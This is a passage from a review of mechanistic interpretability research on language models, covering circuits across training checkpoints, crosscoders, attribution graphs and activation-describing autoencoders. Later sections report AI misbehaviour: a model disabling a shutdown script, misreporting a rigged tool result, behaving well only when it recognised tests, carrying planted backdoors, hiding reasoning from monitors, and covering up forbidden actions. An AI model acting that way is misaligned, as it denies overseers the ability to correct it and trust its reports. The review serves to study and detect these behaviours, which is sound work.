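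They also removed heads from the small models. In those without MLP layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads. In those with MLPs, removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, but interactions between heads and MLPs make it hard to say how much the heads contribute. They did not run this test on the large models.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* fills part of this gap. In this 2025 study, models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters had to learn patterns in artificial token sequences. When the output of every induction head was set to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest did far worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect in any of the models.

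The causal evidence is therefore strong for small models without MLPs. In larger models, induction heads clearly contribute, but nobody has shown that they account for most in-context learning on ordinary text. Some induction heads also do more than copy, so removing them affects more than literal repetition. In the 13-billion-parameter model, for example, one head that passed the copying test also helped translate between English, French and German.

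In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that, for a minimal task and a modified transformer, training stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of these dimensions accounted for the formation of an induction head. Within those three, the training time until the head forms grows with the square of the context length.

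### Running circuit discovery at every checkpoint

Researchers tracking induction heads through training already know what to look for. To follow a whole task, they can repeat circuit discovery at successive checkpoints. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) did this for four tasks (IOI, Greater-Than, subject-verb agreement and the "isn't he" prompts) in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Each model has 154 public checkpoints over 300 billion tokens of training. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG, the gradient-based search, to find the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

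Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens of training, and the ability to do the Greater-Than task followed immediately. Name mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. The 6.9- and 12-billion-parameter models learned IOI about as slowly as the 160-million-parameter model. The researchers tested these two larger models on the task but did not search them for circuits.

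Individual heads changed function during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped being one at 30 billion. Late in training, the main successor head, which promotes the next item in a series such as "12" after "11", lost this behaviour just as a head in another layer gained it. Performance stayed steady during these changes.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues identified the three steps of the finished IOI circuit. At earlier checkpoints, they removed the heads responsible for each step and compared the effect with that of removing every component that could have performed that step. The copy suppression heads, which lower the score of repeated names, and the name movers together accounted for more than 70% of the effect at their step. The shares for the other steps were generally above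 50%. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none of these shares changed sharply when heads swapped roles.

This is good evidence that an algorithm can outlast the heads that carry it out, but it comes from one simple task in one family of models. The evidence on timing is further weakened because the researchers counted a head only if it belonged to the circuit found at that checkpoint, and circuits found before a model can do the task are not very meaningful. A head that already behaved like a name mover might therefore not count until performance improved, which would make the behavior and the improvement seem to appear together.

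In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found less stability in OLMo-2-1B, an open model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They examined ten checkpoints on six tasks, with 500 examples per task. For each example, they took the highest-scoring 10% of the model's 272 heads and MLP layers as its circuit, and calculated what share of these components also appeared in at least 95% of the other examples' circuits. The share was 44–67% in the first 32 billion tokens. It then fell, mostly between 76 and 399 billion tokens, and for IOI it settled at 19–26%.

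They also compared removing the shared components with removing a random set of the same size. For most of training, the model lost 50–70% more of its original accuracy when they removed the larger IOI circuit, based on the top 30% of components, than when they removed the random set. After a final stage of training on curated data, the difference was only 9–13%. The model may have acquired other ways to do the task, or the task's examples may have come to rely on different components. Either way, a circuit found before the final stage would describe the finished model poorly.

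Similar circuits at two checkpoints can also be less informative than they look. In five fully trained models, Li and Subramani found that removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit of attention heads and MLP layers lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Much of what persists between checkpoints may therefore be components, mostly MLP layers, that the model needs across tasks.

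*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (November 2026) followed separate parts of one circuit in larger models, using six checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B and five of OLMo-2 7B, with thirty prompts of each kind. From the first checkpoint on, both models copied a label that had occurred twice in the prompt. They later learned to withhold a label when every label had occurred only once. The 1B model still gave a label on 60% of such prompts after 315 billion training tokens and on 13% after 839 billion, while the 7B model was already at 17% after 42 billion. The ability to look up the label for an item's class appeared last.

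Circuits for recalling facts also change gradually. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that some attention heads in OLMo-7B seemed to take on new roles during training, while the MLP layers were more stable. It also found that the model learned facts about locations sooner than facts about names. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) continued training existing models on new facts. The share of mover heads, which carry information to the end of the prompt, rose from nearly zero while the circuit formed and then levelled off.

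### When a head loses its job

A head that stops showing a behaviour may still be part of the mechanism. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, investigated this in three open models at up to ten checkpoints each. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are dense, while OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu classed a head as a strong induction head if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as that token would get if attention were spread evenly.

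Two thirds of the final induction heads were in place within the first 0.3–2% of training. But the first set of strong heads had a Jaccard overlap of only about 0.3 with the final set in each model, because some heads later dropped out and others joined late. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads fell from more than 150 times the even share to three times or less.

In Pythia, removing the heads that later dropped out lowered accuracy on repeated random sequences by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first formed, but did no harm at the end of training. By then they had become attention sinks, which attend mostly to the first token regardless of the text. One of OLMoE's former induction heads had instead become a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token. Removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Finding the earlier copy is part of induction,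 so this head had apparently moved to another step of the same mechanism.

The final models got only 4–5% of these artificial sequences right, so the effects are small in absolute terms, though Xu compared them with the effects of removing random heads from the same layers. The example shows why a search for one attention pattern can miss part of a circuit.

### Matching features between checkpoints

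Researchers can find the same attention head at each checkpoint because its position in the network is fixed, but SAE features have no fixed position. Training a separate SAE at each checkpoint produces a separate list of features, so feature 500 may mean something different in each one. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) instead took an SAE trained on the unembedding matrix of Pythia-160M at the final checkpoint and applied it to earlier checkpoints, but the SAE reconstructed the early ones badly.

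Another solution is to match the lists of features afterwards. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trained an SAE for every checkpoint and layer it studied, then paired features from neighbouring checkpoints to maximize the total correlation between their activations. A feature counts as surviving if its chain of pairs reaches the last checkpoint. But a broken chain may not mean that the model lost the feature, because even SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features.

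A crosscoder avoids this step by learning one list of features for several checkpoints at once:

f = ReLU(Σ_c W_c x_c + b)

Here x_c is the activation vector at checkpoint c, W_c is a matrix learned for that checkpoint, and f contains the strengths of the shared features. Each checkpoint also has its own directions for reconstructing its activations, so the same feature can have different directions at different checkpoints.

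Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on the middle layers of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and BLOOM 1B, a multilingual model. They estimated how much removing each feature would harm subject-verb agreement at each checkpoint, then divided each effect by the sum over all the checkpoints compared. These are some of the shares in Pythia:

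| What the feature detects | 1 billion tokens | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Pythia's accuracy on the agreement tests rose from near 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, then stayed level. The accuracy curve would not show how the models' features changed. Features specific to the final checkpoint continued to appear after accuracy leveled off, and detectors for word fragments generally gave way to detectors for grammatical categories. In BLOOM, features for single languages merged into shared ones, more so for languages in Latin script than for Arabic and Hindi.

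Bayazit and colleagues estimated the features' effects with gradients, which gives less direct evidence than ablation. People labelled the features by reading the texts that activated them most, and many early features had no clear interpretation. The method is practical for small models, taking about 12 hours on one A100 processor for three checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model, but Bayazit and colleagues expect difficulties beyond 7 billion parameters.

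*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) also used crosscoders and found that most features begin to form around the same point in training, while more complex ones form later. The study relates this to earlier work that divides training into a phase of learning statistics and a phase of learning features.

### Measuring the shape of the loss

Researchers in developmental interpretability try to find such stages without knowing the mechanism first. Barez and colleagues describe the field as the study of training itself, including which stages come before a given mechanism forms. The field's best-known measure is the local learning coefficient, λ, from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics.

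The coefficient, λ, describes how much the weights can vary without raising the loss. The volume of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly like ε^λ as ε decreases. If a network has one weight w and its loss is w², the loss stays below 0.0001 when w is between −0.01 and 0.01, a range of 0.02. If the loss is w⁴, the range is 0.2. The ranges shrink like ε^(1/2) and ε^(1/4), so λ is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴. For a network with d weights, λ is d/2 if the loss rises quadratically from the minimum in every direction, and lower if the loss is flatter in some directions.

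Two networks can have the same loss but different values of λ, so a change in λ can reveal a reorganisation that the loss curve does not show. Researchers have used λ to mark stages of learning in small transformers. But a change in this single number does not identify the mechanism that formed.

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains why the two fields are hard to connect in large models. A pretrained model has no independently identified mechanism against which to check estimates of λ. Near a trained network, these estimates also depend mostly on how steeply the loss rises in each direction, so researchers have to compute ordinary curvature to find out whether λ adds any information.

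### Looking for grokking in pretraining

The toy networks that grokked saw the same examples thousands of times, but language models usually see most of their training text only about once, which leaves little opportunity to memorise a fixed set before generalising. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) adds that the training data come from a mixture of sources and contain duplicates, and that researchers test the models on tasks very different from next-token prediction. The usual comparison of training and test accuracy therefore doesn't work, and grokking needs a new definition.

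Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), in *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, propose a way to separate seen from unseen examples of grammar. They used pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail, and identified the shortest phrase in each that contains both the detail and the context needed to judge it. A pair counted as seen if the phrase occurred in a given stretch of the training data, and as unseen otherwise. Across five grammatical phenomena, the models generalised to unseen pairs only after a delay.

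The definition is sensible, but the result is weaker than grokking in modular addition. Phrases that occur in the training data are probably more common and perhaps easier, which could produce a delay without any memorisation. There is also no counterpart to excluded loss, which showed the addition network switching from one way of answering to another. Muckatira and colleagues found that only a few heads accounted for most of the attention to the relevant context, and researchers could follow those heads through training to look for such a switch.

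### Coincidence and cause

The available checkpoints limit what any of these methods can detect. The table shows when two developments first appeared at the checkpoints that Xu studied, in tokens of training:

| Model | First checkpoint | Three strong induction heads | Half of all heads are attention sinks | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 2 million | 6 billion | 300 billion | 300 billion |
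| OLMo 1B | 2 billion | 23 billion | 264 billion | 3 trillion |
| OLMoE | 20 billion | 20 billion | 419 billion | 5 trillion |

OLMoE already had its induction heads at its first public checkpoint, so nobody outside the project can study how they formed. The 6 billion figure for Pythia is also misleading, because the previous checkpoint in the main analysis was at 1.1 billion tokens and a separate check at about 2.1 billion had already found a strong induction head. That earlier result agrees much better with what Tigges and colleagues found.

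*Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses checkpoints from several model families. It has ten Pythia checkpoints between the start of training and step 1,000, but its first OLMo 2 7B checkpoint is at step 1,000. By then the model had seen about 4 billion tokens, which is near the end of the range in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form.

Gaps between checkpoints can also make separate events look simultaneous. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between the checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens, which could have been one sudden change or several smaller ones. The table does separate induction from the spread of sinks, which came after more than ten times as many tokens in both OLMo models. But in Pythia and OLMoE, large numbers of previous-token heads and of heads that attend to their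 own position first appeared at the same checkpoint as the induction heads, so the timing is not enough to tell which of them improved the model's predictions.

Xu measured how many directions a head's output spans across different prompts, an early signal that can help researchers decide which heads to study. For the Pythia head that was strongest at induction at the end of training, this number rose from 2.6 to 27 by 0.5 billion tokens, before the head showed any sign of induction. Other specialised heads show similar rises, so the measure does not indicate what function a head will develop.

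Repeating the training run can show whether the timing is due to chance. In Pythia-14M, *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that previous-token heads appeared at roughly the same checkpoints with every random seed. But consistent timing could also have a common cause, such as the order in which patterns become useful for prediction.

*How do language models learn facts?* (2025) provides stronger evidence by intervening in training. It studied a plateau during which a model's recall of facts about individuals stayed level. The researchers restarted training from scratch, but replaced the new model's attention patterns with those from a checkpoint of the first run, to test whether the attention at that checkpoint was already useful for learning before performance improved. The results indicated that attention circuits for recall develop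 during the plateau. Like the smeared-key experiment, this required new training runs. Each of the three models that Xu studied had been trained only once, because a second run is expensive even at 1 billion parameters.

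## What the methods have contributed in large models

Conmy, Bills, Nanda and their colleagues developed their methods on models that were too small or too old to be useful products. Researchers have since adapted two of the methods to models that people use. They trace circuits through learned features instead of attention heads and MLP layers, and train language models to describe whole activation vectors instead of single neurons. Training-dynamics analysis has spread less because it needs many checkpoints, which companies rarely release for their commercial models.

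### Attribution graphs

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They used attribution graphs, which show how the features active on a single prompt influence one another and the output. The method, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Circuit Tracing*, introduced, has four main steps:

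1. Train a cross-layer transcoder, a single transcoder for all the MLP layers, in which each feature reads from one layer and can add to the output of several later ones. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.
2. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Keep the attention patterns from the original model, and add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong.
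3. Calculate how strongly each active feature drives later features and the predicted token, and discard the features and connections that contribute little.
4. Label the remaining features by reading texts that activate them, and group features with related meanings by hand.

ACDC finds components that matter on average over many prompts, and someone then has to work out what they do. An attribution graph starts with parts that people can often label, but it covers only one prompt. A single graph therefore can't show whether the model uses the same mechanism on similar prompts. Averaging a faithfulness score over those prompts would begin to test this. The graph also contains error terms that nobody can interpret. Because its attention patterns are fixed, it doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another.

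Transluce took the Dallas question it put to Llama from this study. For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also has a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

To check the graph, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed each group of features in the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the features for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" to find features for California. When they suppressed the Texas features in the original prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

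The changed answers are better evidence than the changes in other features. The intervention holds features at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph, but the procedure does not guarantee that the model will answer "Sacramento".

A graph can also contradict what researchers expect. Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme only when it reached the last word. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". They found such features in about half of the poems they studied.

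These are some of the method's successes. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. When the method works, an experienced user can usually see the overall picture within one or two hours, though checking it can take longer.

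### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Most tools for detecting or changing a model's behaviour, including sparse autoencoders, require training or labelled examples, but a model's own neurons don't. In the second part of their work on neurons, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons could be used for the same purposes in open-weight models. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for a given topic, based on the texts that activate them, their automatic descriptions and the tokens they promote.

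The neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This makes them less useful for familiar kinds of harm, for which a company can collect examples and train a classifier, but more promising for problems that nobody has labelled yet.

The neurons worked better for steering, in which researchers add a vector to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. Shone and Dunlap found that the neurons' output vectors steered behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

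They also compared each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron before finetuning, which is a kind of training-dynamics analysis with only two checkpoints. The finetuned models had known faults. Some had backdoors, which make a model misbehave only when the input contains a trigger. Others had picked up preferences from apparently unrelated data, or showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours and suggested that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining.

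A fault that researchers planted is probably easier to find than one that arose by accident. Training on one narrow behaviour may change a model more obviously than the long and varied training of a commercial model does. These results therefore support the claim that neurons can help an audit more strongly than the claim that an audit would find an unplanned fault.

The comparison is also useful for checking other safety methods. Shone and Dunlap examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Such models score lower on tests of that knowledge, but most unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A test score alone wouldn't distinguish hiding from removal, and hidden knowledge might be recoverable.

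### Training a model to put activations into words

Bills and colleagues described what a single neuron responds to across many texts. Some newer methods instead describe as much as they can about one activation vector, taken from one token of one text. These descriptions cover what the model represents at that token, not the lasting role of any component.

Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Training them requires questions with known answers, for example about a system prompt that the other model had just processed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for known answers with a natural language autoencoder (NLA). It consists of two copies of the model under study:

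- The verbalizer receives an activation vector in place of a token's embedding and writes a description of it, usually a few short paragraphs.
- The reconstructor, which keeps only the earlier layers of the model, reads the description and tries to produce the original vector.

The idea resembles the explanation score, but here the result is also the training signal. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that let the reconstructor get close to the original vector. The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained,

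FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²,

where h is the original vector, ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ is the average vector. An FVE of 0.7 means that the squared error is 30% of what it would be if the reconstructor always produced the average. Before the reinforcement learning, the researchers trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. The finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

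The reward does not require the descriptions to mean what they appear to mean, so the two copies could in principle develop a code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their bullet points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the text.

A more serious problem is that the descriptions contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, one description named a source the passage did not mention. Statements about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and statements that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. Researchers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they can't check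 statements about the model's goals or suspicions this way.

Researchers can test some of these statements by intervening on the model. On the carrot poem, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 also mentioned "rabbit" at the line break. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description to be about a mouse, and used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two descriptions into a steering vector. Adding this vector at the line break changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

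In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steering the model with the edited descriptions made odd answers much more common. This is stronger evidence than the poem, because the edit changed the description of the reward rather than the word the model was supposed to produce.

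### Investigating and monitoring models

NLAs have helped to explain faults in a commercial model. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions repeatedly mentioned that the user might really be a Russian speaker, even before anything in the prompt hinted at it. The researchers therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. This is one of the most convincing cases because the training data confirmed the explanation independently of the NLA.

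In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, as if it had come from the tool. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before using the tool. They referred to deception only at the token where the model misreported the result, so the researchers saw no sign of a plan to deceive. An attribution graph also indicated that the earlier answer had outweighed the tool's. NLAs are quick, but their descriptions are often wrong, so it is sensible to check them with a slower causal method such as an attribution graph.

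Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents investigating a deliberately misaligned model. These agents found the root cause of the misalignment more often than agents with other tools, and could do so without access to the model's training data.

Monitoring for evaluation awareness is harder to validate. A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognises that it is being tested, which may make it behave better than it would in normal use. Researchers can spot this awareness if the model mentions the test in its output, but the model may represent it only internally. To look for such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens in each conversation and flagged the conversation if any description referred to a test.

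Nobody can observe directly whether a model has recognised a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure moved in the expected direction. It flagged tests more often than real use, and it fell when they made the tests more realistic. In a sample of 50 real coding conversations, it flagged only two, both about designing evaluations. The measure clearly picks up something related to evaluation awareness, but these comparisons don't show how many cases it misses.

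Anthropic now runs monitors based on methods that turn internal activity into text, but Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues warned that their attribution-graph method was very likely to miss important computations, so a search that found nothing would be only weak evidence that a model was safe. So far, these tools have been much more useful for explaining known misbehaviour and suggesting where to look than for ruling misbehaviour out.

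### Why two laboratories changed their priorities

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped aiming for complete reverse engineering. Neel Nanda and Arthur Conmy, who led two of the three 2023 studies, co-wrote the announcement. The team now favours "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, find a measurable version of it in today's models, and try the simplest methods first.

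One reason is the team's disappointment with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), on which it spent much of 2024. It now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on practical tasks instead of trying to lower their reconstruction error. For example, it had expected classifiers built from SAE features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. The team still considers SAEs useful for discovering things that nobody thought to look for.

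Another reason is that the most interesting behaviour now occurs in large models that write long chains of reasoning and use tools over many steps, where most existing interpretability methods work poorly. Backup components still make interventions hard to interpret, and there is no sign that models designed to be interpretable will become cheap enough to compete with the best ordinary models.

The DeepMind researchers' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model behaved perfectly on Anthropic's existing alignment tests, but only because it had become good at recognising them. When Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for evaluation awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The vector may also have contained concepts related to misbehaviour, and so caused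 the behaviour it seemed to reveal. The DeepMind researchers doubt this but agree it is important to check.

Researchers sometimes explained a model's behaviour without examining its internals. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro occasionally disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and concluded that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the prompt made clear that shutting down took priority, the model always complied.

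Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later. The team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and explaining how the parts interact, but this proved difficult. Lindsey writes that the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with failed methods. Companies monitor models partly by reading their written reasoning, which may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led to these actions, which the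 models' output may not show.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Many researchers have not followed the two laboratories. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time on the approach. It lists Chris Olah, Lucius Bushnaq and Lee Sharkey among them.

Cammarata has become more optimistic about reverse engineering. If most neurons are legible, as he argues, researchers don't need to train a second network to untangle the first. AI agents could then run experiments on neurons and circuits at large scale. This is a good reply to part of DeepMind's case, because poor results with SAEs count against reverse engineering only if it depends on SAEs. It doesn't answer the objection about long chains of reasoning and tool use, which would be hard to follow even if every neuron had a clear meaning.

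*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a forum post, objects to how pragmatic researchers measure success. They compare interpretability methods on the same tasks with prompting a model or reading its output, which take less work. The post argues that this selects for methods that win the comparison, whether or not they produce understanding. It also criticises NLAs because nobody can trace a statement in their output to a particular part of the activation, and because the verbalizer may invent the reasoning that people want to monitor.

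The post is right about both weaknesses of NLAs, but it goes too far in saying that they also fail as practical tools, since they helped find the faulty training data behind the Russian answers. The broader worry is more persuasive. Important discoveries may come from research with no obvious use at the start, and the DeepMind researchers accept that some of the field should work this way, though they disagree about how much. They also acknowledge that ambitious work has produced useful tools, and attribution graphs are a good example. Lindsey and colleagues built them to explore models with few assumptions, because researchers who only test their own hypotheses may never think of the right one.

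The DeepMind researchers want supporters of reverse engineering to show results on practical tasks, but they do not ask everyone to stop doing it. They say they would welcome even a very complicated method if it worked.
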